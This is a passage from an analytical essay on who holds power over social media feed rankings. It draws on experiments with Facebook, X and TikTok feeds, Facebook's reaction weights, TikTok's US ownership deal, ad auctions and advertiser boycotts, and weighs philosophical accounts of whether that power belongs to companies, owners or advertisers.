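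Both experiments also measured affective polarization, and neither detected an effect on it. The opinions that changed in the X experiment were about policy priorities and current events, which people probably revise more readily than their feelings about a party. X in 2023 also had different content, and a larger share of its users came for politics.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a partly altered algorithm. Using other data from Meta, the paper estimates that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% in this period. This casts doubt on the finding that Facebook's usual algorithm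 shows people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would. It has less bearing on the findings about attitudes, since people's opinions did not change even when what they saw changed a lot.

Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, offered other possible reasons for the null result. Three months may be too short, the platforms had already been around for many years, and people also get political information elsewhere.

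These experiments also can't measure every effect of ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter's feed, points out that ranking may change attitudes indirectly by changing what people post. If a few thousand volunteers switch to a chronological feed, everyone else still writes posts to suit the algorithm, and the volunteers read those posts too.

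### Reordering X from the outside

Researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to run such experiments, and platforms rarely give it. Even when one does, later changes to its algorithm can make the findings obsolete, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics notes in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Researchers who work without the platform avoid that dependence, but according to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), they see less of the data and their work may conflict with the platform's rules.

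Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reordered people's feeds on X without the platform's cooperation. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed, sent it to a language model for scoring and rearranged the posts before the person saw them, which added about three seconds when the feed first loaded. The model checked each post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperating across party lines. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile, and about one post in ten met that threshold before the researchers intervened.

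The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 people who had enough politics in their feeds. The researchers changed nothing for the first three days. They then moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added about 11 such posts a day for others.

Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to roughly three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. But both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the warmer group), and the researchers didn't check whether the changes lasted. About 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

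Reordering posts affected feelings about the other party, but switching the whole algorithm on did not. Switching feeds changes many things at once, including how much entertainment people see, and some of those changes may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post, chosen because they expected it to polarise.

Their result also gives a rough lower bound on X's performative power. X could make the same change itself, which would shift the feelings of users like these by about 2 degrees within a week. The company might lose little by doing so, since the researchers found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

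### What TikTok recommended during the 2024 election

Following accounts matters so little on TikTok that the algorithm's contribution is easier to isolate there than on X or Facebook. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of TikTok's For You feed. Each week for 27 weeks, the researchers set up 21 fake accounts on phones with locations falsely set to New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account first played up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then spent six days playing whatever TikTok recommended. Of the 567 experiments attempted, the researchers kept the 323 that ran properly.

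Accounts that had started with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacks on Democrats. The team's write-up, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, reports that anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw.

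Differences in popularity between Republican and Democratic videos do not seem to fully explain the skew. The team built 48 statistical models to estimate the skew expected from likes, comments, shares and follower counts, and the actual skew was substantially larger than every estimate. But the accounts were only days old, and the starting videos did not match perfectly. The Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to politicians, and TikTok may treat an interest in one differently from an interest in the other.

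A fake account has no opinions to change, so the audits measure only what TikTok showed. The team also surveyed 1,008 real users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they saw content favourable to their own side. The survey result fits the audits, but it doesn't show that the videos persuaded anybody.

### How small effects add up

The search advertising example shows how small effects can add up, as Lazar argues. Being in the top slot gets an ad one extra click for about every 208 times it appears, or about 4.8 million extra clicks over a billion showings.

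The same arithmetic applies to opinions. One of the Meta studies covered 208 million US Facebook users, according to Axios' *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023). A ranking change that altered the views of one in a thousand of those users would affect 208,000 people.

In a hypothetical election with 10 million voters, one candidate is on course to win by 20,000 votes. Half the voters use a ranked feed, and the ranking leads one in 400 of those users, or 12,500 people, to switch from the leader to the rival. Each switch takes a vote from the leader and gives one to the rival, so the margin moves by 25,000 and the rival wins by 5,000. The chance that the feed changed any given user's vote was only 0.25%.

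An experiment would almost certainly miss an effect of that size. With 1,206 people, the X estimate for policy priorities had a margin of error of 4 points either way. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a margin of 0.25 points would require 256 times as many people, or about 309,000. By the same rough calculation, even the 23,377 people in the like-minded experiment would leave a margin of about 0.9 points. A null result in a study of this size can rule out large effects on the average person, but it can't rule out an effect that could decide a close election.

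This doesn't mean that feeds decide close elections, because the example assumes that all the switches go one way. If the ranking moved 12,500 people towards each candidate, the result would stay the same, but performative power would still include all 25,000 changes, as it included Ana's and Ben's. The 4.7-point shift on X can't be converted into votes either, because people changed their priorities without detectably changing their party.

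### From an effect to its holder

The formula for performative power measures what a firm can do, but it doesn't settle whose power this is. Hardt and colleagues chose to put the firm's possible changes into F. One could instead put in an advertiser's possible bids, or the replies that a large group of users could agree to post, and calculate a score for them. The formula also includes changes whose effects nobody at the firm could have predicted. A company that could swing an election only by accident would score as highly as one that knew how to do it, but on Russell's definition only the second would have the power to swing it.

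The experiments also don't show what causes a feed's political tilt. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. The conservative tilt of X's feed in 2023 may therefore not be due to Elon Musk, who bought the company in 2022. It might come from the company's choices, from what users tend to react to or from what creators post. Switching on the whole feed tests all of these together, so it can't separate their effects. Part of the lasting effect also came about through people's own decisions to follow new accounts.

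The researchers who studied TikTok say they cannot tell whether the skew they found towards Republicans was deliberate, emerged from the system's response to the available videos, or both. They had earlier found that YouTube's recommendations in the US leaned left, so not all recommendation algorithms skew towards Republicans.

For a week, Piccardi and colleagues decided how many hostile posts the participants in their experiment saw, and X had no say in it. But X's ranker had selected the feed they rearranged, and other users had written the posts. The participants' ratings of the other party would have been the same if X had made these changes.

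## Is it the company's power?

In the toy case, raising the weight on replies from 1 to 10 put the angry post above the news report. X could make the same change to its real feed by editing one number in a configuration file, and it would not need permission from its users, its advertisers or the people who write the posts. X could also replace the objective, or go back to showing everyone the newest posts first.

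The best reason for calling the power the company's is that the company can change the feed on its own decision. In Morriss's terms, the ranker is then only the vehicle of that power. The company could train another ranker if somebody deleted this one, whereas the ranker would stop if the company shut down and nobody paid for the servers. Most accounts of power also require that the holder could have acted differently, and the company plainly could have, since it picks one ranking out of many.

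Lazar thinks the power is normally the company's. People with their own goals design and deploy feeds, search engines and messaging apps, which do not "spring up from the ground like mushrooms", as he puts it. He therefore reads "the algorithm exercises power" as shorthand for its designers or deployers exercising power. He adds, about language models, that when one company designs a system and another deploys it, the two may exercise power in slightly different ways. TikTok's American feed has recently become an example of this split.

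### Power from inside a relationship

Lazar also thinks that feeds give companies an unusual kind of power, which he calls intermediary power. It belongs to a go-between who carries messages between people. Iago has it in *Othello*, because much of what Othello believes about his wife reaches him through Iago. Extrinsic power, by contrast, sets the conditions under which people deal with each other without controlling what they then do. A city council can close a square at night, and a legislature can ban threats, but two people who meet in the square can still say what they like and risk the penalty.

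A feed also works from the inside. If the ranker puts a friend's post in nine-hundredth place, the user can't disobey the ranking and probably never learns that the post exists. Lazar compares extrinsic power to the banks of a river and intermediary power to the bonds between the water's molecules.

Lazar argues that feeds combine the reach of a law with the flexibility of a human go-between. Go-betweens can adjust to each person but can handle only a few people, while laws and languages shape millions of relationships but change slowly. The head of a company can therefore alter how billions of people encounter each other, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he decided that Facebook's News Feed should spread less politically polarising material. Critics of social structures often struggle to name anyone who could change them, but they can usually name someone who could change a feed.

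### What companies rank for

In *Recommendation Power* (2026), the legal scholar Jens-Uwe Franck and the economist Martin Peitz offer a narrower concept for the same position, combining two older ideas. Information power comes from selecting and ordering what users see. Intermediation power comes from standing between businesses and the customers they depend on the platform to reach. A platform has recommendation power when its ranking both steers users' choices and determines which businesses reach them.

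Intermediation power in this sense requires that users depend on the platform, whereas Lazar's intermediary power requires only that their messages pass through it. A musician who depends on TikTok to reach her audience is subject to both, while someone who posts holiday photos for his cousins is subject only to Lazar's.

Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, give a simple scoring rule for a shop:

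score = v − αp

Here v is the platform's estimate of what an item is worth to the user, p is its price, and α is the weight the platform gives the price. Suppose one pair of headphones is worth $120 to a customer and costs $100, and another is worth $90 and costs $50. If α is 0, the more expensive pair ranks first, 120 to 90. If α is 1, the score is the customer's net gain, and the cheaper pair ranks first, 40 to 20. The order flips when α passes 0.6. The company chooses α, much as X chooses the weight on a reply.

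Franck and Peitz sort the objectives behind such choices into sixteen categories. One is a benchmark, the ranking an independent adviser would give, and the other fifteen are reasons a platform might depart from it.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice |
| Immediate value | Earning from other sellers' transactions; selling the platform's own offers; extracting more from users; sponsored recommendations; creating advertising space; learning preferences |
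| Future value | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; dependence on the company's ecosystem; preserving the platform's position as gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; platform integrity and safety |

The length of the list supports the view that the power is the company's, because a company that could rank a feed in only one way would have little to decide. But an outsider who sees a skewed ranking can't tell which objective produced it, since the same skew can serve several purposes. Franck and Peitz warn that differences in ranking do not by themselves reveal the mechanism behind them.

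### How a company can want something

Several accounts of power require a holder with aims, and it isn't obvious that a company has aims beyond those of its staff. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that it can have them. On their view, a group is an agent if it has goals, forms views about how things are, and acts on those views to pursue its goals reasonably consistently. It needs a procedure for settling what it thinks, but not a mind separate from its members' minds.

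Their main argument is that a group's view can differ from the view of most of its members. Suppose three directors have agreed to adopt a new ranking only if the present one harms users and the new one would reduce the harm. (The example is invented, but it has the form that List and Pettit discuss.)

| Director | Does the present ranking harm users? | Would the new one reduce the harm? | Adopt it? |
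|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bo | Yes | No | No |
| Cy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on each column separately, the company ends up believing that both conditions hold and refusing to act on them. To avoid contradicting itself, the board could vote only on the two conditions and accept the decision that follows from them. The company would then adopt the new ranking, although two of its three directors oppose it. It would be odd to call that decision Ada's, since she could not have imposed it, or Bo and Cy's, since they opposed it, so it seems best to call it the company's.

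Lazar is more sceptical. He thinks a relation between a person and a company can so far always be reduced to a relation with the people who steer the company. His view fits some companies better than others. We can check by borrowing Abizadeh's test and asking whether the feed would change if one person's wishes changed. If so, the power is at least partly that person's. If the feed would keep following the same targets whoever held the job, "the company" is the better answer.

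Formal control matters here. The US Justice Department's legal opinion *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) takes owning a company to mean controlling it. Its example is Zuckerberg, whom people generally recognise as Meta's owner because his super-voting shares keep him in control. An ordinary investor with some Meta stock does not own the company in that sense.

But formal control doesn't show where a particular ranking weight came from. Engineers may propose a number and test it before an executive approves it. In that case, the executive resembles the president in Dahl's example, who announces policies that the head of sales suggested.

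### The night Musk's post lost to Biden's

On 12 February 2023, Elon Musk and President Joe Biden both posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles during the Super Bowl. Biden's post received about 29 million views and Musk's about 9 million. Two days later, the newsletter Platformer reported that a cousin of Musk's had messaged engineers at Twitter (now X) in the middle of the night, and that about 80 people had worked on the low reach of Musk's posts. According to Platformer, they changed the code so that his posts skipped the usual filters and had their scores multiplied by 1,000, and the company later reduced the multiplier. Many users found their For You tab full of Musk's posts. Musk joked about the flood of posts but did not confirm the 1,000 figure.

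If the report is accurate, this was Musk's power more than the company's. The change didn't go through any procedure to weigh it against the company's goals, and if Musk had wanted fewer views, the engineers would presumably have given him fewer. But he had this power because he owned and ran the company, and a different owner could have given the same order. The ranker only sorted by the scores it was given.

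Musk got his posts into other people's feeds, but nobody measured whether anyone came to agree with him.

Staff who know which posts annoy the owner might rank them lower without being told to, as the godfather's men killed the police officer. Abizadeh would still call this the owner's elicitory power. It would be very hard to detect from outside because there would be no instruction to find.

### Who runs TikTok's American feed?

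X has one owner who can give such orders. At TikTok, several companies now share the functions that X keeps under one roof.

US politicians had long feared that China's government could use ByteDance, TikTok's Beijing-based owner, to shape what Americans see. About 43% of US adults under 30 regularly get news from TikTok, more than from any other social media app, according to a Pew survey cited by Ortutay (2025) for the Associated Press. A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of the US app or face a ban, and ruled out continued cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. On 22 January 2026, a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over much of the US business.

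The software firm Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each own 15% of TikTok's US joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and other investors hold the rest. The venture set out most of the division of work in its founding press release, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*.

| Function | Who has it |
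|---|---|
| Owning the algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses it to the venture |
| Retraining, testing and updating it on US users' data | The venture |
| Hosting it | Oracle, in its US cloud |
| Reviewing the source code | The venture, with Oracle's help |
| Deciding what content to allow | The venture |
| Advertising, e-commerce and marketing | US entities of TikTok's global business |

*Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) describes the ownership and the licence, and cites a Bloomberg report that the licence fee might reach half of the venture's US profits. Beijing would have had to approve an outright sale of the algorithm.

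The Justice Department concluded in July that the venture operates independently and is revising the algorithm. It relied for the facts on a letter from the venture's own general counsel. In an earlier letter to the venture, Senator Ed Markey (2026) argued that the licence was the kind of continuing relationship that Congress had meant to end. He asked whether ByteDance had handed over the code in a single transfer or would keep monitoring and overseeing it, how the venture would review ByteDance's updates, and which of the two would design and train each model. He also cited an official estimate, made before the deal, that reviewing TikTok's roughly two billion lines of code would take three years.

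Markey illustrates his worry with a hypothetical case in which ByteDance sends an urgent security patch containing a hidden change to the ranking. The venture can install the patch at once, unchecked, or review it properly while its users remain exposed. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot on its own change how it works or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property.

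Retraining alone would also give the venture less power than it may seem to. In the toy case, training produced the probability that a user would reply, and the company separately chose the weight, or how much a reply was worth. A venture that could retrain the model but had to keep ByteDance's weights would control only the probabilities. The word "update" in the press release may also cover the weights, but it leaves open who sets the objective.

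Ownership of the code is weaker evidence of control over the feed than the political argument suggests. If ByteDance delivered a single copy and cannot reach Oracle's servers, it can collect its fee and negotiate renewal, but it can't move a video up anyone's feed. If it supplies regular updates that nobody can fully check, it may still be able to do so. The answer depends on the terms of the licence, and Markey was still asking for a copy of the licence four months after the deal.

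### Did the feed change with its owners?

Within days of the transfer, users accused TikTok of hiding posts critical of President Trump and of the immigration agency ICE. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said his office had confirmed cases and ordered an investigation. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre.

A group of political scientists tested the accusation in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* by counting public posts from 1 to 29 January that contained certain keywords. Posts mentioning ICE or Trump fell almost to zero on 25 January, but so did posts mentioning "recipe" and "oscar", and the political posts returned about a day later. Views followed the same pattern. An outage explains this much better than censorship does, because a censor would have no reason to hide posts about recipes.

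The researchers could not see individual For You feeds, and they do not rule out a change to the recommender. If a small number of posts had been suppressed, the totals would not have shown it.

Later data also show no sign of heavy suppression. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April. When they treated every hourly reading as separate evidence, one side's videos seemed to reach far fewer people relative to their follower counts, and the usual test put the odds against chance at more than 10¹⁴⁰ to 1. But repeated readings of the same video are not independent evidence. When they compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared, and the results rule out moderate or large suppression on the two topics with enough videos, Trump and Israel/Palestine.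 There is no comparable data from before the transfer, and the view counts probably include many people outside the United States, whose feeds the venture does not run.

These findings are evidence of what the new owners have done with the feed, but much weaker evidence of what they could do, which is what matters for Morriss. The venture may have the power to censor even though there was no censorship in January. Even if the accusations had been true, they would not have shown whether the venture or ByteDance was responsible.

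### Facebook's points system

Facebook's history is a bigger problem for the view that the company holds the power, because the company changed its feed and did not get the result it said it wanted. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

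The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen, that Facebook had scored posts by the interactions they received. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. Long arguments produce many comments, so posts that started them could score highly. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it now reached more people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg resisted some of the fixes his staff proposed because he feared that they would reduce engagement.

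The documents also show that comments and other interactions had been falling in 2017, which worried the company. In Franck and Peitz's categories, the change could therefore belong under welfare, as Zuckerberg presented it, or under engagement and retention, and we can't tell which from the weights.

The Washington Post reconstructed the history of the emoji reactions from the same leak. From 2017 Facebook counted every reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. It cut this to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts that attracted angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and abuse. The company later cut all reactions to one and a half likes, and in September 2020 it set the angry face to zero. People then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before.

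Facebook had no trouble changing the feed, but in 2018 it seems not to have known how to make conversation friendlier. It would have needed that knowledge to have the power to do so.

### Changing a feed and getting a result

One could object that a company has no power over effects it did not foresee. Russell's definition supports this. Nobody has suggested that Facebook wanted Polish parties to become nastier, so on his account that result was not an exercise of its power. Lukes and Haglund would answer that Facebook could have chosen other weights.

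The objection also weakens with time. It holds reasonably well for 2018, but by 2019 Facebook's data scientists had linked the angry face to misinformation, and the company kept rewarding posts that drew it until September 2020. On List and Pettit's account, what a group believes depends on its procedures, which suggests how to judge whether the company knew or only a few data scientists did. If the finding reached the people who set the weights and they left the weight unchanged, it is hard to see what more the company would have needed to know.

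A company might also argue that it has little choice. If it makes its feed less gripping, users leave for a rival, advertisers follow, and shareholders replace the management with people who will restore the old ranking. On this view, executives at Meta or TikTok are about as free to change the ranking as a shopkeeper is to double prices. If every company that ranked differently went out of business, it would make sense to call the power structural and stop asking who at the company was responsible.

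The evidence suggests that competition leaves companies some freedom over how they rank feeds. Facebook saw no measurable drop in activity when it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Piccardi and colleagues also detected no drop when they moved hostile posts down people's X feeds. In 2018 Zuckerberg announced a change that he expected to reduce use of Facebook, and the share price fell, but nobody could remove him for it because of his voting shares. Twitter's decision to multiply Musk's scores by 1,000 is also hard to explain by competitive pressure. These were fairly small changes, however. No large platform has stopped ranking by engagement altogether, so nobody knows what that would cost, and a company's freedom probably shrinks as the change becomes more expensive.

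The more serious difficulty is that a lever gives little power to someone who doesn't know what it does. Suppose a company would like hostility between its users to fall over the next year. If it does nothing, the chance of this is 0.5. It has two new rankings available, one of which always reduces hostility and one of which always increases it, but it can't tell which is which. If it picks one at random, the chance is still 0.5. In Barry's terms its luck is 0.5 and its decisiveness is zero, even though either ranking would change millions of people and the company's performative power is therefore high. If a trial then identifies the right ranking eight times out of ten, the chance of success rises to 0.8 and the company's decisiveness to 0.3. (The numbers are invented.)

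The example shows that "the company controls the algorithm" conflates two powers. The power to change the feed requires only access to the code and the authority to use it, and companies have it almost completely. The power to obtain a chosen social result also requires knowing what the change will do. The X experiment found that the algorithmic feed shifted some opinions, but it gives no reason to think that X could have chosen those opinions in advance. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the EU told TikTok in November 2026 to change its feed. A company can certainly do that, but an order to make users less hostile would be much harder to obey.

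Companies can acquire some of the missing knowledge by testing. They can show a new ranking to 1% of users and compare them with everyone else within days, while outside researchers have to recruit volunteers and build browser extensions. But such a test misses how others respond once everyone has the new ranking. A Polish party does not rewrite its campaign for a feed that only 1% of its readers see. Franck and Peitz describe the same problem in online markets, where sellers respond to the rule that decides who is visible. The estimated effect of a rule can depend on whether sellers' behaviour is held fixed or allowed to adjust, and sometimes the difference is between a benefit and a harm.

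This limits how precisely any company can steer, as Lazar accepts. He thinks the social results of these systems are often unintended and depend partly on how users resist them or adapt them to their own ends. But a company that keeps the behavioural records, runs the tests and decides which outcomes to measure also has some control over how much it knows about those results. Facebook's staff could link angry-face reactions to misinformation because they had the data and looked. A company that counts only replies and viewing time is partly choosing to know very little about how its feed affects people's opinions.

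## Is it the advertisers' power?

Companies measure viewing time closely because advertisers pay for it. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik et al., 2026) puts TikTok's 2024 revenue at about €21 billion, the vast majority of it from advertising. The best argument for calling the power the advertisers' is that they are a platform's real customers, since most users pay nothing, and a business that keeps displeasing its customers has to change or shrink. X can rank posts however it likes, but it risks losing advertising revenue if advertisers dislike the results.

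People who say that advertisers control the feed may mean that advertisers choose what users see, or only that they limit what a platform can afford to show. Advertisers might instead merely profit from a feed that somebody else controls, which would not be power over it.

### How an ad wins its place

When a feed has room for an ad, the platform typically runs an automatic auction. Meta multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that this user will respond, then adjusts the result for the ad's quality, so an advertiser has to bid more to win with an ad that people tend to hide or report. Here is an invented auction for one user, with the last three columns in dollars per thousand views.

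| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted clicks per 1,000 views | Bid × response | Quality adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $5 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Shoe shop | $2 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Mobile game | $1 | 20 | 20 | −8 | 12 |

The bank wins. In many auctions of this kind, the winner pays only enough to beat the runner-up, here $14 per thousand views. The bank chose its bid, but the platform's model predicted that its ad would get three clicks per thousand views. If the model had predicted two, the shoe shop would have won with the same bids.

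If the bank stops advertising, the shoe shop takes the slot and only has to beat the game's bid of $12. The platform therefore loses $2 per thousand views rather than the full $14, and with thousands of bidders the gap would usually be much smaller. One advertiser can do little damage by leaving, but the price can fall sharply if most of the bidders leave.

The price of a thousand views also connects the auction to the ranking of ordinary posts. An app that shows one ad a minute at $10 per thousand earns 60 cents from someone who stays for an hour. The bidders largely determine the $10, but the company can try to keep that person for 63 minutes and earn 63 cents. Its ranker can estimate how long each post will hold them. Viewing time becomes the objective even if no advertiser has asked for it. The shoe shop would probably prefer a customer who saw one ad, bought the shoes and closed the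 app.

### Who sees the ad

Advertisers choose the content of their ads but don't fully control who sees them. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook and targeted the same audience each time. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Facebook's system had delivered each ad to the people it predicted would respond. In a related test, the researchers made the pictures almost transparent, so that software could read them but people could not, and the skew remained. This suggests the skew came more from Facebook's automatic analysis of the images than from users' reactions. Meta has since changed how it delivers such ads.

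Solarova and colleagues studied commercial posts on TikTok, including many that never go through an ad auction. They ran three pairs of fake accounts for ten days, each pair posing as a minor and an adult with the same interests, and used AI models to classify the 7,095 videos collected. EU law bans platforms from targeting ads at minors by profiling them, and the study found no sign of this in the ads TikTok had sold. But the law's definition of an advertisement excludes videos that brands pay creators to make and videos that brands post about themselves. Those videos did match the minors' interests, five to eight times more strongly than TikTok's own ads matched the adults'. The match was strongest for videos that nobody had labelled as advertising.

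Three pairs of accounts is a small sample. If the result holds up, TikTok's recommender is finding customers for brands that did not buy this targeting from TikTok, which is close to what Barry meant by luck.

### When angry posts lose money

Advertisers might still affect ordinary posts by making some of them unprofitable. Suppose a platform tests two rankings, one of which moves angry posts up. People watch for 5% longer, so the platform can show 5% more ads, but advertisers pay 8% less to appear in that feed. (The numbers are invented.)

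| Ranking | Ad views a day | Price per 1,000 views | Revenue a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry posts low | 1,000 million | $10.00 | $10.00 million |
| Angry posts high | 1,050 million | $9.20 | $9.66 million |

In a test, the angry posts reduce revenue by 3.4%, so the platform demotes them. No advertiser has asked it to, and none of them needs to know about the test.

Barry and Dowding would call this luck, because the advertisers get a calmer feed without doing anything to bring it about. Abizadeh would ask whether the ranking would change if the advertisers' wishes changed. If they stopped minding angry posts, the price would recover and the platform would move the posts back up, so this looks like the elicitory power of the mafia godfather. But a lower bid is an action, so the comparison fits best when the platform demotes the posts because it expects bids to fall.

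Why advertisers would pay less also matters. They may dislike having their names next to insults, in which case the platform is serving a wish about the posts. But perhaps angry people buy fewer shoes, and bidding software lowers the bids automatically. Then an advertiser who came to love angry posts, but still wanted to sell shoes, would get the same calm feed. Abizadeh could reply that the feed still serves the advertisers' wish for sales, much as low taxes serve capitalists' wish for profit. That seems right about sales, but the platform isn't serving any wish of the advertisers about which posts people read, so "luck" is the better word for their position on that question.

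Something like the demotion in this example has happened. *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025) reports that the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content to appeal more to advertisers. The ban drove away many of Tumblr's users and destroyed a forum important to trans people and sex workers.

Even when advertisers dislike a kind of post, the platform has a financial reason to remove it only if their dislike costs more than the posts earn. In the example, the extra viewing makes up for any drop in ad prices of less than about 4.8%. If prices fell by 4%, revenue would still rise by 0.8% and the platform would keep the angry posts.

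A few big brands would struggle to cause the demotion by themselves. Facebook said in 2019 that its top 100 advertisers accounted for less than 20% of its revenue, or under 0.2% each on average. If only those 100 objected to angry posts, they would have to pay at least 24% less before the posts lost Facebook any money, even if no other bidder made up the difference. A shop that spends $50 a week has no more say over the feed than Abizadeh's small business owner has over taxes.

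Dowding's test is harder to pass, because the advertisers must be able to get their way even if the platform wants something else. Facebook in 2020 and X from 2023 are two cases where the platform did want something else.

### The 2020 Facebook boycott

Advertisers had won a similar dispute with YouTube in 2017. A journalist found big brands' ads on videos linked to terror groups, and companies including Procter & Gamble and PepsiCo stopped advertising on the site. YouTube responded by making it harder for channels to earn advertising money, which changed how its creators made a living.

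After a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, American civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July. The campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, objected to how Facebook handled hate speech. About 1,100 advertisers joined, including 200 large corporations, but Procter & Gamble stayed out. Hill cites an estimate that the participants' advertising was worth about $7 billion to Facebook. If that was a year's spending, a month's pause put about $580 million at risk, less than 3% of the $21 billion or more that Facebook took in that quarter. Its revenue did not dip. Zuckerberg said Facebook would not change its policies because of "a threat to a small percent of our revenue".

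Facebook did, however, create a senior civil rights position, put warning labels on some contentious posts and ban Holocaust denial. Hill thinks the boycott contributed by adding to public criticism of the company, which suggests that the advertisers' names mattered more than their money. These changes affected what Facebook allowed or labelled, not what its feed ranking optimized for. Two months after the boycott, Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, but its own data scientists had given it a reason to do so the year before.

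Facebook replied to the campaign's demands by pointing out that it belonged to the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, or GARM, which the World Federation of Advertisers had founded in 2019. GARM brought large advertisers and platforms together to agree on which kinds of content were unsuitable for ads, such as terrorism, obscenity and "debated sensitive social issues". Hill argues that these standards encouraged platforms to remove too much, because GARM judged platforms by how often ads appeared beside harmful content and how well they removed it. If so, advertisers had more influence over content through routine standards than through a public boycott.

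### The advertisers who left X

Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and cut many of the staff who worked on user safety. Large advertisers left, and in 2023 he publicly swore at them. EMARKETER's *Does Trump's election signal a turnaround for advertising on X?* estimates that the platform's ad revenue fell from $4.14 billion in 2022 to $2.00 billion in 2023. Lazarus (2026) reports in *New filings exposing Elon Musk's financials for X in the U.K.* that X's revenue in Britain fell by another 58% in 2024.

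This was far more expensive than the Facebook boycott, but it did not bring back the old rules, and X made its definition of hateful conduct more permissive. On Dowding's test, then, the advertisers had little power to change what X showed, though they had a lot of power to cost it money. They kept some control over which posts appear next to their ads through X's brand-safety rules.

Many advertisers have since come back. Digiday's *X's advertiser base is beginning to resemble its pre-Musk era* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and American Express among X's ten biggest US advertisers of the year, along with Musk's own xAI and SpaceX. SpaceX now owns X, and its stock market filing, quoted in *SpaceX's IPO Filing Shows Elon's Twitter 'Business Genius' Was a Fantasy*, reports that advertising revenue grew by $116 million in 2025. But the recovery is partial at best. The SpaceX unit that contains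 X and xAI took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone once made in a quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

Fear may have brought some advertisers back to X. An analyst quoted by CTV News (2025) said many advertisers might regard spending on X as a cost of doing business, to protect themselves from legal or financial trouble. If she is right, X had power over those advertisers by Dahl's definition, because it got them to buy ads they would not otherwise have bought.

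### GARM in court

The legal risk became real in August 2024, when X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several companies, including Mars and Unilever. X later added others, such as Nestlé, Lego and Shell. *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* (Webster, 2024) reports that GARM halted its work within days of the suit because it could not afford to fight the case.

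X alleged in a lawsuit that GARM had organised a boycott in which advertisers withheld billions of dollars, causing X's auction prices to plummet. *Plaintiff X Corporation's Response to Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2025) cites an email in which the energy company Ørsted told GARM that it had stopped advertising on Twitter because of GARM's recommendations. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a commentary hostile to the lawsuit, cites other emails in which GARM's head told advertisers to make their own decisions.

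The emails are relevant to whose power this was. If GARM coordinated the withdrawal, it gave its members a joint power that none of them had alone, and it might have counted as a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. If each company decided independently to withdraw, X could have lost just as much money without any group having decided to cause the loss.

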